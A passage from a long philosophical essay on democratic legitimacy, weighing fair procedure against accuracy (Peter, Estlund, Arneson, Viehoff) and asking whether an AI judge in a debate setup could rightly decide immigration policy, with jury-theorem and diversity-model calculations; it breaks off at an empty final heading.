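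Someone who judges procedures only by their outcomes could count agency as one of the good outcomes. Participation would then be one good among others, and a large enough gain elsewhere could justify giving some of it up. Peter would presumably answer that people who disagree about values will also disagree about how much participation to give up for other gains. That seems a good answer, though the argument supports giving everyone some part in the decision better than it supports giving everyone an equal part.

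Her other argument is about learning. Sen says democracy has a constructive function, because people learn from each other through public discussion and even their idea of what they need depends on that discussion. A debate that begins between workers and families might reveal that people on both sides mind the long waits for a decision more than the size of either quota. Anyone who fixed the ideal outcome before the debate would have missed this.

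Peter acknowledges that a more sophisticated theorist who cares only about outcomes can value discussion as a means of finding the best one. So the argument from learning doesn't establish a pure view unless she can show that learning matters in some other way. To show this, she appeals to dissent. If a procedure is supposed to track correct answers, people who still disagree afterwards seem simply mistaken, but their criticism may reveal a poorly understood problem. Estlund can agree that dissent is useful, and he does not ask the losing side to change their minds. Peter objects that he uses accuracy only to select among procedures, so learning itself plays no part in his explanation of why democratic procedures are valuable.

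Peter considers an alternative that Elizabeth Anderson developed from John Dewey's work, in which democracy is a kind of experiment and dissent is a sign that a policy is not working. Peter thinks this explains learning well but assumes too much agreement about goals. People who want different things from an immigration policy may not agree on what would count as success.

#### The conditions of fairness

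Political fairness requires at least the equality that makes a procedure recognisably democratic. Many theorists of deliberation also require substantively equal opportunities to participate, and Peter leaves the exact standard open. For epistemic fairness she suggests four conditions from the philosopher of science Helen Longino:

- There are public forums for criticism, and they are not on the margins of the discussion.
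- Critics and defenders of a claim respond to each other.
- There are publicly recognised standards that people can appeal to when they criticise a claim, and people can criticise the standards too.
- People have roughly equal intellectual authority, so that wealth or position doesn't pass for knowledge.

These conditions apply from the start of the process, when people gather facts and frame the options. In the immigration case, they would cover how those two policies became the options.

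On the usual account, somebody knows a claim only if it is true and they have a justified belief in it. A good method of inquiry is then one that tends to produce true beliefs. Longino instead defines knowledge by the process that produces it. A claim counts as knowledge if it has survived criticism from a variety of perspectives under the right conditions, and there is no further test of whether the process has reached the truth. This lets Peter say that deliberation produces knowledge without appealing to a procedure-independent standard.

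This account of knowledge is controversial, but for value questions a pure proceduralist may need only something weaker. People can leave a discussion with a better understanding of how each policy would affect families and employers, and of what their opponents care about, and still disagree about which policy is right.

But much of that understanding consists of ordinary facts. Suppose a discussion met all four conditions, yet everyone ended up believing that 5,000 families were waiting for a decision when there were 50,000. The discussion would have gone wrong even though it treated everyone fairly. The sensible response is to require accuracy about facts and only fairness about values. Peter does not make this division, and it would be hard to draw in practice, but without it her view seems to allow too much factual error.

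### The coin again

Peter replies to Estlund's coin-flip objection that deliberation does more than choose an outcome. It also affects what people want and which options reach the agenda, and a coin flip does neither. This is a good reply if the coin replaces the discussion, but it does not address Estlund's lottery after a full discussion, because by then people have already learned from the discussion. Peter also accepts a weaker form of the objection, that pure proceduralist views which ignore knowledge leave it unclear what the learning contributes.

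Waldron's formula does better against the lottery after discussion. A coin gives every opinion equal weight, but the weight is zero, and his principle asks for as much weight as equality allows. He cites a theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952, which makes the difference precise. For a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that meets three conditions:

- It treats all voters alike.
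- It treats both options alike.
- It responds to changes of mind, so that if an option is tied or ahead and one voter moves towards it, that option wins.

A rule that declares every vote a tie and then flips a coin meets the first two conditions but fails the third. The third condition does not depend on whether voters tend to be right.

"Queen for a Day", in which a randomly chosen voter decides, is harder to dismiss than the coin because people's opinions affect the odds. Suppose you are one of 101 voters and each of the others is equally likely to vote either way. Your vote has about an 8% chance of deciding the result under majority rule and about a 1% chance in the lottery, so majority rule gives everyone more influence. But if each of the others has a 60% chance of voting for one particular side, your chance under majority rule also falls to about 1%, and with a more lopsided electorate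 it is lower still. A member of a permanent minority would have more influence in the lottery. Pure proceduralists may have to accept that this lottery is a reasonable alternative to voting, though that is much less embarrassing for them than accepting the coin.

Estlund has two responses. The first is that equality and influence are separate values. Three friends who don't mind which film they see might be happy to choose at random, yet insist on equal votes if they do vote. So the principle that recommends voting must include something besides equality. This is true, but a pure proceduralist can accept it and say that people have a claim to be heard, and that fairness requires meeting everyone's claim equally.

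The other response is more serious. Estlund regards fairness as a fallback. If we agree on the best policy, we adopt it. If we don't, we might agree on who would choose best, or failing that, on satisfying as many preferences as possible. We arrive at pure fairness, which is a random choice, only if we disagree about all of these. Anyone who stops at voting therefore still judges outcomes by whether they reflect what people want.

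But imagine an AI system could predict exactly how everyone would vote, and the government enacted the predicted result without holding the vote. The outcome would reflect what people want as well as any election could. Many people would still object that nobody had asked them, and the objection seems reasonable. If it is, part of the value of voting lies in actually having a say. Estlund could refuse to call having a say a matter of fairness, though he says his concern isn't about the words. So the answer to the coin flip seems to succeed, provided pure proceduralists base their view on an equal claim to be heard and not on bare impartiality.

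The political philosopher Ben Saunders argues that Estlund, who calls fairness a "thin and only occasional value", gives up too much of it. This criticism seems at least partly right, because the absurdity of deciding by coin flip shows only that impartiality is not enough. It does not show that accuracy is the missing element, or that more accuracy could make up for a loss of fairness.

Estlund can reply that he keeps a presumption against unequal authority, and that not every decision calls for a fair procedure. Parents who pay their own children's tuition, instead of choosing children by lottery, do nothing unfair. But one would expect fairness to matter a great deal when someone imposes a policy on people who disagree with it. That makes fairness hard to do without in such cases, though not sufficient.

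### Can a fair verdict be a mistake?

Someone who wanted the policy that reunites more families might call the verdict against it legitimate but wrong. A pure proceduralist may not be able to make sense of this. Monaghan (2022), in *The Limits of Instrumental Proceduralism*, calls a theory fallibilist if it allows a verdict to be legitimate but incorrect. He says pure proceduralism, including Peter's, is not fallibilist, because it rejects any outside criterion by which a verdict could be incorrect.

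The losing side's remark is consistent. Richard Wollheim thought it a paradox of democracy that a citizen who voted against a policy can say both that the state ought not to enact it and that the state ought to, because the majority chose it. Waldron replies that any theory will have this feature if it covers both what ought to be done and how to decide when people disagree about that. But this reply is easy for him because he accepts that there may be a truth about what ought to be done.

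A pure proceduralist might define a mistaken verdict as one that a perfectly fair discussion would not have reached. Destri (2017), in *Right or Wrong, It's Democracy*, criticises similar ideas in Jürgen Habermas and Joshua Cohen for turning the ideal discussion into a standard for outcomes. An omniscient dictator who could reconstruct that discussion in his head would meet the standard better than a real democracy. An AI system that could simulate the discussion would do just as well, and the actual procedure would no longer matter.

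A pure proceduralist might deny that there is any standard of correctness, or might only decline to use one when explaining why a verdict is legitimate. On the second view, the losers can think the verdict was wrong, and may even be right, but its legitimacy does not depend on whether they are. Peter is not entirely clear about which view she holds. She says that a focus on correctness is misleading, yet she also says that dissent can help to transform "unjust" arrangements, which would be odd if fair procedures could never produce injustice. The fallibility objection counts against the stronger claim that there is no standard of correctness, which a pure proceduralist does not need to make.

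Some of the difficulty remains, because pure proceduralists make no use of correctness and so cannot look for patterns in a procedure's errors. Monaghan argues that a procedure confers legitimacy only if its failures are spread fairly evenly over the population. Suppose the conclusions of a series of immigration debates repeatedly give too little weight to the family ties of one small community. Epistemic proceduralists can count this pattern of error against the procedure. Pure proceduralists can object only if the community was denied a say or nobody responded to its criticisms. This is a real disadvantage, but a smaller one than it seems, because epistemic proceduralists would have to show that the conclusions undervalued the family ties and didn't just differ from the community's own view of them, which brings back the problem of the answer key.

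### Who says what is fair?

People disagree about fairness as well as about immigration. Destri points out that even if everyone accepted that democracy is fair, this would not settle whether they should prefer a more populist, more liberal or more expert-led version of it. If a disputed standard of correctness cannot justify a procedure, it is unclear why a disputed standard of fairness can.

Waldron answers that we have to choose some procedure, so we have to consider reasons for and against procedures, however much we disagree about them. He adds that this disagreement does not entitle anyone to impose their own view of the original question. Christiano has objected that we would then need a further procedure to settle disputes about procedures, and so on without end. Waldron replies that Christiano has not shown that this regress is vicious. These replies explain why we cannot avoid arguing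 about fairness, but not why a disputed view of fairness should take priority over a disputed view of accuracy.

Destri argues that every defence of a procedure appeals to some value that is logically distinct from the procedure. On the outcome-only view, the procedure is a means to that value, and another means might work better. On what she calls intrinsicalist views, among which she counts Peter's, the value cannot be realised without the procedure, as Christiano thinks public equality cannot be realised without democracy. Destri seems right that no one can defend a procedure without assuming some values. But a standard for judging procedures is not a standard for judging outcomes. A rule that gives both sides equal time does not imply that one immigration policy is better than another, and people can agree to the rule before they know who will win.

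Probably the best reason for putting fairness ahead of accuracy is that, although people dispute both, disputes about fairness are less likely to divide them along the same lines as the question they are trying to settle. The advantage is only a matter of degree. For example, some people think that relatives abroad should have a say in whether a country admits them. That is a view about fair procedure, but most people who hold it probably also favour the policy that reunites more families.

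Peter's conditions of epistemic fairness raise a similar problem. Why should a fair discussion require people to answer their critics rather than, say, defer to their elders? The obvious reason is that criticism exposes mistakes, but that is a reason to think the procedure tends to be right. Peter would say that the conditions have value in themselves, perhaps because answering people is a way of respecting them. Respect may explain why critics deserve a reply, but it is less clear why it would require the reply to be a good one.

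## The outcome-only view: let the most accurate judge decide

Pure proceduralists struggle to keep accuracy out of their account of a fair discussion, and people who hold the outcome-only view think they should stop trying. On this view, if we want fewer mistakes, the decision should go to whoever makes the fewest, and on immigration policy that could be an AI system.

In *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, the philosopher Richard Arneson (2019) states the view as a rule that a society ought to have whichever system of government would bring about the best consequences, as judged by impartial moral principles. Only the comparison matters, so a system with miserable results is still the right one if every feasible alternative would do worse. The rule leaves open what counts as a good result, which could be well-being, respect for rights, or even a society whose members treat each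 other as equals. Arneson supports democracy, but only because he expects it to work better than the alternatives.

### Is an equal vote worth anything in itself?

If an equal vote had value apart from its results, we would have some reason to keep it even when an expert would decide better. The philosopher Steven Wall argued in *Democracy and equality* (2007) that the ideal of political equality, on its most plausible interpretations, has no independent power to justify a form of government. Wall says this supports the outcome-only view indirectly. It removes one rival view, but a defender of democracy could still appeal to something other than equality, as Peter does with learning.

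Arneson questions whether equal votes produce equality. He pictures mid-twentieth-century Northern Ireland as a working democracy in which Catholics can vote, speak and organise, but a permanent Protestant majority passes laws that subordinate them in a rigid hierarchy. A ruler with no rivals, by contrast, might keep everyone else equal to one another. These cases show that equal votes are not sufficient for equality, but they are less effective against Christiano, who thinks equal votes are a necessary part of it.

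In Arneson's main example supporting rule by the competent, five people are stuck high on a mountain and must climb down on a single rope. Three are experienced climbers and two are novices. The novices propose giving everyone an equal say, since the decisions affect everyone equally. The experienced climbers refuse and impose their own decisions, which they can do because they are stronger. Arneson sides with them because he thinks nobody has a right to take part in decisions if doing so makes the decisions worse and causes serious, avoidable harm to others. He thinks this holds even if a wrong turn would mean only broken bones or an extra freezing night, or if the descent lasts for the rest of their lives. The experienced climbers could let a novice leave the rope and go down alone while still refusing to let the novices endanger everyone else, so they aren't overruling the novices for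 the novices' own good.

A vote on immigration policy also affects other people, so voters may be in the position of the novices. But all five people on the mountain share the goal of getting down alive. Suppose a fast route would save four of them from frostbite, while a slow one would give an injured member a better chance of surviving. The climbers know the odds on each route, but it isn't obvious that climbing experience qualifies them to decide how much frostbite to risk for one person's life. Choosing between admitting workers and reuniting families is at least partly the same kind of decision.

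### Power without entitlement

*Democracy is not intrinsically just* (Arneson, 2009) begins with the line "things belong to people who are good for them", from Brecht's play *The Caucasian Chalk Circle*. Arneson denies that experts have any right to power, though the line may suggest that they deserve it. Selfless people who knew everything relevant to politics might make better laws than voters do and still leave society worse off, if voting makes people more public-spirited or more willing to cooperate.

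*Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique of Estlund's argument, adds that the feasible options may depend on who is choosing. If employers and local councils would cooperate only with elected politicians, a legislature that picked its second-best policy could still do better than an AI that picked the best policy open to it.

Wall (2022), in *Natural Aristocracy, Instrumentalism, Equality and Excellence*, contrasts the outcome-only view with natural aristocracy, the view that the most competent people have a claim to rule that goes beyond the good their rule would do. He imagines two sailors who would steer a ship equally well, one through skill and the other through luck. Someone who knew this and cared only about outcomes would not mind which of them took the helm. A supporter of natural aristocracy would choose the skilled sailor, because they think it fitting for competent people to do the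 job.

On the outcome-only view, it doesn't matter whether an AI understands fairness, as long as its verdicts are right. Natural aristocrats would presumably want to know whether it does before giving it power. The outcome-only view makes the case for rule by AI easier to state, since nobody has to show that an AI system deserves power.

### Raz's test

Arneson's rule is for choosing institutions, while Raz asks when one person's commands bind another. In *The Problem of Authority*, he revises and defends his answer, the "service conception", on which an authority must be useful to the people under it. Its central condition is the "normal justification thesis". As restated in *The Service Conception*, it requires that you would conform better to the reasons that already apply to you if you tried to follow the authority's commands than if you did not. The matter must also be one on which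 acting for the right reasons is more important than deciding for yourself, which probably excludes choosing whom to marry.

Suppose you run a business and have a duty to treat local and foreign applicants fairly, but you often misjudge what fairness requires. If you would treat them fairly more often by obeying an AI's instructions, the AI passes the central part of the test. You should then follow even some of its mistaken instructions, because checking each one against your own judgment would bring back your errors.

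The test applies to each person separately. An AI that judges better than you may judge worse than your neighbour, in which case it would have authority over you but not over your neighbour. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that the test does not capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. One difficulty is that most democrats think a legislature's laws bind even an unusually wise citizen who might do better by ignoring them.

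Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, starts from an argument like Raz's and concludes that political experts will rarely qualify as authorities. He adds the conditions that people can reliably identify the expert and that most members of the society converge on the same one. He writes about people but says that, with adjustments, the discussion also covers bodies such as legislatures, and it seems to fit AI systems too.

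Viehoff says that to gain by obeying an expert, you must be better at identifying the expert than at answering the original questions. This seems slightly too strict, because how good you must be at identifying the expert depends on what happens if you choose badly. Suppose you get immigration questions right 60% of the time, the best AI system gets 90% right, and its rivals get 30%. You will get more questions right by obeying the system you choose, provided you choose the best one more than half the time. If the rivals get 50% right, you only need to choose the best one more than a quarter of the time.

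But even that may be difficult on value questions. Someone who can't make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits. Viehoff argues that you can check a record of moral judgments only against your own considered moral views, so people who disagree will pick different experts.

People could converge on one judge without checking its accuracy, as children obey their parents just because they are their parents. For example, citizens might all obey whichever AI system the government installs. Viehoff doubts that such policies are worth adopting, and the safety of this one would depend on how good the government's reasons were for choosing that system.

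Viehoff still allows experts a large role. Voters may consider competence when they choose representatives, and a chief scientist may have authority over how to limit a disease if citizens already have a duty to limit it. Similarly, an AI could direct how officials carry out an immigration policy that the legislature has chosen. Viehoff also sets aside whether expertise could make coercion legitimate, so his argument counts more directly against an AI's authority than against its legitimacy.

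### What makes the AI boss?

Estlund's reply to rule by experts grants them a great deal. The blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians sets out the argument he opposes in three steps, which for an AI would run:

1. Some political questions have correct answers.
2. The AI knows more of these answers, or finds them more reliably, than other people do.
3. This justifies giving the AI political authority over them.

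Estlund accepts the first two steps in the case of human experts, but thinking that the third follows from them is the expert/boss fallacy. In an exchange published by Cato Unbound (2006), he compares the case for giving economists extra votes to the inference "I'm right about what the law should be. Therefore I should rule." Some further principle has to connect knowledge with power. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that majorities boss people too. Estlund agreed, and explained in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that the question "What makes you boss?" sometimes has a satisfactory answer.

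Estlund points out that when a system gives some people extra power, everyone else can ask "why them and not me?" He thinks a satisfactory answer must be acceptable to all qualified points of view, and that no expert's claim to expertise is likely to meet that standard. Majority rule is easier to justify because it singles nobody out.

Estlund's *Why Not Epistocracy?* tests this on a difficult case, John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people more votes. Estlund grants that a well-educated population tends to rule more wisely, and that it may be unreasonable to deny this. It doesn't follow that giving educated people extra votes would help, because they may share other features that cancel the benefit. If racists were more likely than others to seek an education, for example, the harm from their racism might outweigh the benefit of their education.

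Everyone might likewise agree that an AI knows more and reasons more carefully than any legislator, and still reasonably worry about undetected biases from its training.

Mulligan replies that objections of this kind would rule out democracy and every other plausible arrangement along with epistocracy. Estlund can say that majority rule at least involves no insulting comparisons between citizens. But his theory also requires democracy to do better than chance, which people can reasonably doubt, so Mulligan's reply has some force.

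Jason Brennan, whom Caplan quotes in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, applies Estlund's question to the voters. He claims that ignorant or irrational people have no right to rule over others, not that experts have a right to rule. This is a fair challenge to universal suffrage, but it is incomplete as an argument for AI, because taking power away from bad voters does not settle who should have it instead.

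### Peter's dilemma

In *The Epistemic Circumstances of Democracy*, Peter (2016) uses the example of experts to challenge people who defend democracy by its results. Peter imagines a town where the decision to build a bridge depends only on whether the bridge would be stable. The town engineer can work this out, so voting on it would be redundant, or even crazy. Peter generalises this into an "authority dilemma". If someone can establish which decision is correct, we can either follow that person, in which case the decision isn't democratic, or insist on voting, in which case we need a reason to vote other than finding the correct answer.

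She thinks Estlund faces the same dilemma, because anyone who says that democracy is the most accurate acceptable procedure must be able to tell which decisions are correct, and could then simply make them. But we can have evidence that juries are generally reliable without knowing who is guilty in each case, so her conclusion doesn't seem to follow. Estlund also treats accuracy as one requirement among several, so a more accurate expert does not make democracy redundant unless the expert is acceptable too. Arneson can accept the dilemma, since he would give up democracy wherever something else worked better.

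Peter thinks democracy belongs where nobody has the engineer's standing. Her example is a minimum wage that might increase unemployment. Experts, politicians and citizens have all looked at the evidence, and they regard one another as peers, equally likely to be mistaken. Neither side can show that the other has made an error. She argues that each side then has reason to move towards the other's opinion.

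In this later work Peter grants that beliefs should aim at accuracy. She denies only that legitimacy can depend on a standard that nobody can consult independently. This makes her pure proceduralism more plausible but also more vulnerable to AI. If a system had the expertise on value questions that an engineer has on bridges, people would not be its peers, and her argument for letting them decide would no longer apply.

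### If the AI could prove it

Suppose an AI gave verdicts on value questions for twenty years without any power to enforce them, and people on all sides repeatedly came to agree that it had been right and the legislature wrong, including many who had at first thought the opposite. Accuracy on values is so hard to show that it is doubtful anyone could assemble such a record, but suppose someone did.

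Most of the replies would then weaken. People could identify the expert and converge on it, as Viehoff requires. Waldron would let accuracy count, because people on all sides could see it. Estlund's theory might even favour the AI, since it calls for the most accurate procedure that all qualified views can accept. The expert/boss fallacy would still be a fallacy, but we could now say what makes the AI boss.

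The record would still not show that the AI should decide alone. In his essay on epistocracy, Estlund cites Aristotle's point that the wisest person usually does better by deliberating with others. The best performer on a test would do better in a group with the next best than alone. Aristotle allowed an exception for someone so superior that consulting others would gain nothing. To show that an AI was such an exception, its supporters would have to compare it with a legislature that took its advice, not just with one that lacked it.

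Objections based on equality might survive in part. Arneson notes that Niko Kolodny, who defends democracy as part of living together as equals, requires citizens to have equal influence, even if that means none. A random process that no citizen controlled would therefore satisfy him on this point, and an AI that nobody controlled might too. But if a company could retrain the AI, or officials could switch it off, they would have power over others that the others did not have over them. And anyone who thinks people have a claim to be heard would object even to an AI that nobody controlled, because it would give no one any influence.

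### When errors cost lives

Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, considers how much that claim can weigh against better decisions by comparing voting with running one's own life. Adults have a right against interference even when they choose badly, but the right has limits. We interfere with young children because their judgment is so poor, and presumably we deny them the vote for a similar reason. If an AI were as far ahead of adults as adults are of children, it is unclear why adults should keep the vote. They have a weaker claim to the vote than to running their own lives, because votes impose decisions on other people. One difference is that children eventually get the vote, whereas adults who handed power to an AI might never get it back.

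Estlund raises the same challenge against his own theory, asking why acceptability to all qualified views, many of them mistaken, should matter so much if it means giving up decisions that would be far more just. He leaves the question open but denies that it is unanswerable.

Arneson describes a beach where a boatload of refugees sinks offshore and only a few sunbathers have lifeguard training. As with the physician directing a rescue in the street, the others ought to obey the lifeguards because they can't do their duty to help otherwise. If everyone could see that an AI's decisions about admitting refugees would save a thousand more lives than the legislature's, it seems that citizens ought to follow the AI for the same reason. But this authority comes from the duty to rescue, so it would not extend to deciding whether the remaining places should go to workers or families.

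It is harder to say what officials should do if they have good evidence that the AI would save lives but many citizens reasonably doubt it. On Estlund's view they may not impose its verdicts, while on Arneson's they should if they can expect better results overall, including the effects of any resistance. Misplaced confidence in the AI would also lead to deaths, so the high stakes do not clearly favour imposing its verdicts.

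Arneson himself is cautious about such confidence. He says we have no idea how to build a neutral test of moral competence. The alternative is to empower a party committed to a particular conception of justice. He calls this the "Bolshevik strategy," and it has a horrible record. Training an AI on one conception of justice and putting it in charge would be a version of that strategy. So even officials who cared only about results would have good reason to keep the AI as an adviser until the doubters could check its record for themselves.

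## Why group procedures might find right answers

Building a record like that could take decades. It would be quicker to explain why a procedure should be accurate. Epistemic democrats think the aim of democracy is to "track the truth", a phrase Peter quotes from the political theorists Christian List and Robert Goodin. They have several explanations of why its procedures should succeed. But these explanations are about people who vote, argue and live with the results, and an AI debate differs from that in ways that affect each one.

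### The jury theorem

The oldest explanation is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published in 1785. An odd number n of people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- Competence: each voter has the same probability p of being right, and p is more than 1/2.
- Independence: whether one voter is right has no bearing on how likely the others are to be right.

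The majority is right if at least (n + 1)/2 of the voters are, so the probability that it is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), with k running from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. Under these assumptions, P rises as n grows and approaches 1.

If three voters are each independently right 55% of the time, the probability that a majority is right is 0.55³ + 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or about 57%. With 101 such voters it is about 84%, and with 1,001 it is more than 99.9%. But if each voter is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 16% of the time, and adding more voters lowers that further.

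We can't tell from the votes alone which of these situations we are in. Suppose 60% of a very large electorate chooses the first immigration policy. If the voters are independent and equally competent, each of them must have had either a 60% or a 40% chance of being right. Goodin, in a paper with Estlund, thinks narrowing the possibilities to two helps considerably, but we still have to decide between them. Without an answer key to check against, each side can say that the voters were competent if they agreed with it and incompetent if they didn't.

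The theorem also requires a standard of correctness that is independent of the procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) entry explains that even someone who thinks societies construct moral facts can accept such a standard, as long as the society constructed them before the vote.

### Why a hundred copies are not a hundred voters

The basic form of AI debate has a single judge, so there are no votes to count. It would be easy to run 101 copies of an AI judge and go with the majority, but the copies would not be independent, so the theorem does not show that this would turn a mediocre judge into a good one.

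Voters can make the same mistake without talking to each other. A secret ballot stops them from copying one another's votes, but they may have read the same misleading report or learned to think about the question in the same terms. Suppose each of 101 voters is right 55% of the time. If they always judge independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If a common cause gives them all the same judgment half the time, and they judge independently otherwise, the majority is right 0.5 × 55% + 0.5 × 84% of the time, or about 70%. Adding voters cannot raise this figure above 77.5%.

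Other patterns of dependence reduce a group's accuracy more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability. Suppose that probability is one half, and everyone, including the leader, is right 55% of the time when judging alone. If the leader is wrong, only about 27.5% of the others will be right, so the majority will almost always be wrong too. The group is then right about 55% of the time, no better than the leader.

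Copies of one model have a very strong common cause, because the same training formed their judgment. If they all read the same transcript and their answers involve no randomness, they will all answer alike, and 101 of them amount to one voter. Language models usually do involve some randomness, so the copies may split, but voting removes this random variation and strengthens whichever way the model already leans. If each copy has a 60% chance of choosing the better of two policies, a majority of 101 copies will choose it about 98% of the time. If each copy has only a 40% chance, the majority will choose it about 2% of the time. With enough copies, accuracy over many questions therefore comes close to the share of questions on which the model leans towards the better policy.

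Judges from different companies would be better, to the extent that they make different mistakes. But companies train their models on much of the same text, often by similar methods. Researchers can count how often two models make the same error on factual questions, but on value questions they can count only how often the models agree, which could reflect shared insight or shared bias.

Even judges trained in entirely different ways would be reading the same debate. If the debater defending the family policy overlooks the best argument for it, none of the judges will see that argument. Holding several separate debates with different debaters would probably make the verdicts more independent than adding judges to one debate would.

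### Estlund's objections and the replies

Estlund gives several reasons not to rest democratic authority on the theorem. One is that political choices often have more than two options. Even if the final choice is between two, they may not be the best two that were available.

List and Goodin deal with part of this objection. They proved in 2001 that if there are enough independent voters, and each is more likely to choose the correct option than any other, the correct option will almost certainly get the most votes. With five immigration policies, it would be enough for each voter to have a 24% chance of choosing the best one and a 19% chance of choosing each of the others. But the proof does not help if the best policy is not on the ballot. In an AI debate where the organisers assign each side its answer, whoever writes the two answers has already settled much of the question. Under the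 original rules, the debaters pick their own answers, which is better, though they have reason to pick what they expect the judge to like.

Estlund also points out that voters must beat chance by a significant margin, and that we can't assume they do. He illustrates the theorem with 1,000 people who are each right 51% of the time, and says that a majority of them is almost certain to be right. But the probability is only about 73%, and raising it to 99% would take about 13,500 people, so the margin matters even more than his example suggests. He also mentions an individual accuracy of 50.00000001%, at which a majority vote of everyone in the world would be hardly more reliable than a coin toss.

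Bias is the most serious problem. Voters can do worse than a coin flip, as the example of Nazi race laws showed. Estlund explains this by arguing that people's opinions form systems, and someone with a bad system can be wrong nearly every time. Adding more such voters makes the verdict less likely to be right.

Defenders of the theorem reply by changing its assumptions. Goodin and Spiekermann, in *An epistemic theory of democracy* (2018), reinterpret competence and independence so that jury theorems apply more widely. In an earlier theorem by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, for example, voters share evidence that may be helpful or misleading, and they judge independently given that evidence. They need not always be competent, as long as they beat chance by any given margin at least as often as they fall short of it by the same margin.

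Suppose that in 70% of cases the shared evidence is helpful and each voter has a 65% chance of being right, while in the other 30% it is misleading and the chance is 35%. A single voter is then right 56% of the time, and a majority of 101 voters is right about 70% of the time. Accuracy rises with group size but never exceeds 70%, the share of cases in which the evidence is helpful.

This seems an improvement, since accuracy of 70% is about as modest as Estlund's theory needs. The revised theorem also avoids another of his objections, reported by Peter, that arguments from Condorcet's theorem require too much deference from the people who lose the vote. But it still assumes that voters are competent more often than not, and a prejudice that affects a whole class of questions would violate that assumption. The theorem shows that a mostly sound electorate does better if it is larger, but not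 that any actual electorate is mostly sound. Applying it to a panel of AI judges would mean assuming that training has left them with leanings on value questions that are right more often than wrong, which is what we hoped to establish.

### Does diversity beat ability?

Jury theorems are about choosing between options already listed, while another explanation concerns how groups find good options. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, simulated algorithms searching for the highest value on a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Every algorithm had three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checked the point at each distance ahead in turn, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when all three checks failed. In a group, each algorithm started where the one before it had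 stopped, and the search ended when none of them could find an improvement.

The individual algorithms differed little in ability. In one run with step lengths of up to 12, the best scored 87.3 on average and the worst 84.3. Hong and Page then compared groups of ten over 50 trials. The ten best algorithms working together scored 92.6, while ten chosen at random scored 94.5. With step lengths of up to 20, the scores were 93.5 and 96.1. Hong and Page attribute the difference to the best algorithms being similar, so that they tended to get stuck in the same places.

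Hong and Page also offered a theorem. It assumes that no algorithm always finds the highest point, that from any other point at least one algorithm can reach a higher one, and that one algorithm is the best on average. Under these assumptions, for some group size, a randomly drawn group will outperform an equally large group of the best performers from a bigger random draw.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore uses this kind of reasoning to defend democracy in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (2012). She argues that the quality of a group's decisions depends more on how differently its members think than on how able each member is. Elsewhere she claims that inclusive discussion and majority rule with universal suffrage together give democracy an advantage over "any variant of the rule of the few". If this is right, epistocracy would be less accurate than democracy,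 and democrats could resist it without Estlund's requirement of general acceptability.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argues that Hong and Page's work cannot support conclusions about people. Their theorem is false as stated. In her counterexample, two points have the same value, so the algorithms can pass the search back and forth between them without ever reaching a higher one. Assuming that no two points have the same value repairs the theorem, but Thompson thinks the repaired version is trivial.

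To show why, Thompson imagines six algorithms, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce a group that includes all six, which together always find the highest point. Keeping the best fifty of 10,000 throws will almost certainly produce fifty copies of the best algorithm, which the theorem assumes do no better than one copy. So the result is only that six different algorithms beat one of them working alone. It has no bearing on hiring, because an employer can't hire the same applicant more than once.

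Thompson also reran the simulation and found that groups with the greatest possible diversity, by Hong and Page's own measure, did worse than the median random group. This casts doubt on whether diversity, at least as they measured it, explains the result. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which reports another replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models don't provide reliable evidence of when.

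One of Thompson's objections is weaker for AI, because models, unlike people, can be copied exactly. Someone who filled a panel by test score alone might well end up with fifty copies of the top model, and the theorem, trivial or not, gives a reason to replace some of them with different models. But the theorem understates how useful the copies are, since copies of a language model can divide up a task and the algorithms in the theorem cannot.

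A bigger obstacle for value questions is that the model's algorithms all agree about which of two points is higher, while someone who puts workers first and someone who puts families first disagree about which of two policies is better. What one considers an improvement, the other may consider a loss. A diverse group might still find a third policy that both prefer, perhaps one that processes every application faster. But after that they would have to decide how to trade one goal against the other, and the model does not show how to do that.

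AI debate is not well suited even to finding the third policy. In the simulation, each algorithm starts from the best point found so far and tries to improve on it. A debater has no reason to improve its opponent's answer, because only one side can win.

### What an exchange of reasons adds

Estlund thinks that if democracy is modestly accurate, this is mainly because people discuss things before they vote. The participants in his ideal discussion are looking for an answer that is correct regardless of what they conclude, so they can be wrong. Other theories define the right answer as whatever an ideal discussion would produce, and these usually give every participant a veto, which no real democracy could do. Estlund's participants don't need a veto, so actual discussions can at least resemble theirs.

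Discussion makes people's judgments more alike, and so less independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the gain in competence usually matters more, because each judgment then draws on information and perspectives that only some people had before. In one of its hypothetical examples, discussion raises each person's accuracy from 40% to 80%. Before the discussion, a majority of 101 independent voters would be correct about 2% of the time. Afterwards, they would be correct 80% of the time, even if they had lost all independence and voted alike. Discussion can also make people less accurate, for instance when everyone follows a bad opinion leader.

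How much people gain from discussion depends on how much they differ to begin with. Two copies of one model have the same information, so neither gains much from the other. In an AI debate, the judge is the one who learns. A debater can mention a fact the judge didn't know, point out an error by the other side, such as counting the same workers twice, or show that the other side's argument would also justify something the judge finds unacceptable. This can help with value questions because people's views on them often depend on factual mistakes or conflict with their other beliefs. Learning through discussion is probably the mechanism that carries over best to AI debate.

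This argument carries over to AI debate only in part, because information flows only from the debaters to the judge. At a public meeting, someone who has waited six years for a visa can bring up a problem that nobody else had thought of. The judge of an AI debate hears only what the two debaters find useful to say, and some relevant considerations may help neither of them. For example, if both immigration policies under debate treated refugees unfairly, neither debater would gain by mentioning it.

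### Learning from mistakes

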